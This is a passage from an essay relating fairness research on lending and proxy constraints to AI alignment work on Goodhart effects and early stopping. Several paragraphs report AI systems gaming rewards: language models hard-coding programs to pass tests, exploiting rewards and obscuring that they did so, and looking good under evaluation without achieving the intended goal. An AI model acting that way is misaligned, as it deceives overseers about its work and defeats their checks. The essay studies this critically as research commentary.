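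Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how closely they made the proxies match the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

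Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer states the largest angle θ that she thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy rises, per unit of change in the policy, less than sin θ times as fast as it could without boundaries. In the delivery example, the limit is sin 27°, or about 0.45. After the day fills up, the proxy rises only 0.32 times as fast as before, so training stops at two deliveries of each kind. If the designer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 18°, the limit would have been 0.31 and training would have continued. With a correct limit, early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

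The lending example resembles this more than it resembles the theorem about omitted attributes. As the penalty on the gap increases, the bank finishes lending to one fifth of group A before it moves to the next, and each new fifth benefits less from loans than the last. A regulator who chooses a moderate penalty is in effect stopping early. The match is inexact because Karwowski and colleagues vary how thoroughly an agent pursues a fixed reward, whereas a higher penalty changes the bank's objective. To know where to stop, the regulator also needs some idea of how badly the gap can misrepresent group A's welfare.

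The geometry also distinguishes misspecification from a Goodhart effect. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the true reward falls as soon as training moves in the proxy's direction, so the proxy was misspecified from the start. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the proxy almost always helps at first and does harm only later, which is a Goodhart effect. Early stopping is a good remedy only when the first steps help. In the disease example from Weerts and colleagues, where group A had twice the risk, every step towards equality by treating fewer people in group A left someone without a treatment they needed, so stopping early would have limited the harm without helping anyone.

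*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, because the stated objective will always differ somewhat from the intended one. The fairness cases support such a limit as a precaution, but when a regulator's criterion is misspecified, replacing the criterion matters more than softening the penalty.

### Harm that arrives late

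Anyone who plans to stop optimising when things get worse has to notice the decline in time. Liu and colleagues' work on how decisions affect people later is most clearly relevant to alignment on this point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the harm in their model. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though they concede that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for a person to revise the proxy as the world changes. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, the person should choose the attributes that would add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, the person should choose revenue and engagement at the start, when they are at 3 and the other two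 attributes are at 6, but would gain nothing by favouring any attribute once all four are at 5.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. Neth adds that the person must also measure every attribute, in which case she hardly needs a proxy. He prefers the modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse overall and then looking for a better proxy. He acknowledges that a proxy's effects may be delayed and that other causes may hide them.

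Delay could defeat Neth's rule in the lending illustration. Suppose a regulator tightens the penalty each year, so that the bank lends to 20% of group A in the first year, then 40%, 60% and 80%. The change in credit scores from each year's loans becomes known two years later. In the fourth year, the bank is making loans that will lower group A's mean score by 0.75 points, but the regulator has results only for the first two years, which show the change improving from +10.5 to +14.25. The regulator sees the first sign of a decline in the fifth year, when the third year's result becomes known.

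A similar problem could arise for an AI assistant that gives financial or medical advice. If developers train it on ratings users give right after a conversation, and the advice takes months to do good or harm, ratings may keep rising while the advice gets worse. Developers could test for this by training versions of the assistant under different amounts of pressure to earn high ratings, then following some users of each version long enough to see the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already noted in work on alignment that maximising clicks may damage a social network's engagement with its users in the long run. The lending work adds a way to calculate how the harm varies with the strength of a constraint.

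### Where the comparison breaks down

The bank in Liu and colleagues' model chooses cut-off scores, so it cannot satisfy demographic parity in a way nobody had imagined, and a regulator can read its whole policy from two numbers. Reward hacking often surprises people because the system searches a much larger space of behaviour. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites work from 2025 on language models that wrote trivial or hard-coded programs to pass automated tests instead of solving the general problem.

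Recent AI models may also make the evidence unreliable. Neth cites research from 2025 in which language models exploited their rewards in coding and problem-solving and obscured that they had done so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learn to look good under evaluation without achieving what their developers wanted. The lenders in the fairness models cannot do anything like this, so if parity lowers group A's credit scores, the drop will be visible in the scores.

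One reply is that a system needn't be clever to cause this harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how clever the robot is, only that it keeps improving its proxy. The lending case supports a similar conclusion for constraints, since even an open and simple rule can hurt the people it was meant to help. That is a good reason to test a constraint on a capable system. But the lending case doesn't show which loophole the system will find, so it is a poor guide to the most alarming part of reward hacking.

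Another difference is that the bank wants profit, which is not the regulator's goal, so it chooses the most profitable way to comply. An AI system arguably has no interests beyond those its designers give it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this objection and reply that a system can still act like an employee with interests of her own. It shares its designers' goal in principle, but it acts on the stated reward. When that reward differs from what people value, the system may increase its reward at their expense.

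A single reward function can also contain a counterpart to the profit motive, for example when developers reward a system for being useful and penalise it for violating some measure of safety. Training then tends to satisfy the measure in whatever way sacrifices the least usefulness, just as the bank closes its gap in whatever way sacrifices the least profit. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested language models using instructions rather than training. Instructions meant to reduce bias made the models worse at recognising when a difference between groups mattered. The conflict between two objectives therefore applies to AI alignment more closely than the details of the bank example do.

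Fairness disputes, such as the one over COMPAS, are also about whose values should count. The formal work on proxies mostly leaves out such disagreements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one person with one utility function. Neth allows the utility function to represent many people's welfare, but assumes someone has already settled how to weigh one person against another. A designer who adopts either model without first settling whose values count, and how much, ignores much of the fairness debate.

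Alignment has the same problem whenever a system affects more than one person, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat it as part of alignment research. Following the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they argue that individual preferences alone do not determine what is best for a society. Any answer requires a collective judgement and will conflict with some people's values. They suggest that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would condemn. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows how people would react if she broke it. This approach seems promising where a community agrees, but it would not have told a court which error rates to equalise, because the community was divided. The lesson from fairness research is that a designer can face a conflict between reasonable criteria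 that no better formula will remove.

A last objection is that alignment researchers did not need lending to discover that proxies fail, because they had their own examples. OpenAI published the boat-racing case in 2016, and Karwowski and colleagues cite collections of similar cases and earlier experiments with deliberately flawed rewards. They also cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against a learned reward and found that performance, measured by a more trusted standard, rose and then fell. Alignment researchers can run such experiments many times and measure the true reward in each.

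Finding similar curves in different problems is still somewhat reassuring, since a peculiarity of video games is unlikely to explain a result about loans. But this support is weaker than it looks, because the lending curves come from models and simulations, and a model in which loans eventually hurt borrowers will produce a curve that rises and falls. The real cases in the fairness literature, such as the hospital algorithm and Amsterdam's welfare model, are better evidence that proxies fail in institutions, but they do not show that the failure gets worse as optimisation gets stronger.

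### Whether alignment researchers have used the findings

The reference lists of three alignment papers contain no study of delayed impact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite five papers on fairness in machine learning, all about how to define or achieve fairness at the moment of decision. Their paper came out in the same year as Liu and colleagues' study, so they had little opportunity to cite it. Karwowski and colleagues, in 2023, cite no work on fairness criteria. Neth cites Thomas and Uminsky and a 2022 paper by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrariness and fairness in algorithmic decisions, both as work on the failures of current systems. Three papers are a small sample, and other alignment researchers may have used the delayed-impact findings, or learned from them without citing them.

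The comparison with contracts has had a clearer influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their theorem partly as a study of incomplete contracts, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers. He had called fairness an alignment problem, but the later paper's worked example is content recommendation. Later work on the theorem includes Neth's critique, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea of incomplete contracts to language models, but describes the specific implications as underexplored.

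Fairness research and AI alignment took most of their shared ideas from other fields. Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy, and the theory of incomplete contracts comes from economics and law. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Karwowski and colleagues, Thomas and Uminsky, and Neth all refer to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Alignment researchers already knew the law well when Weerts and colleagues used it to criticise fairness constraints in 2022.
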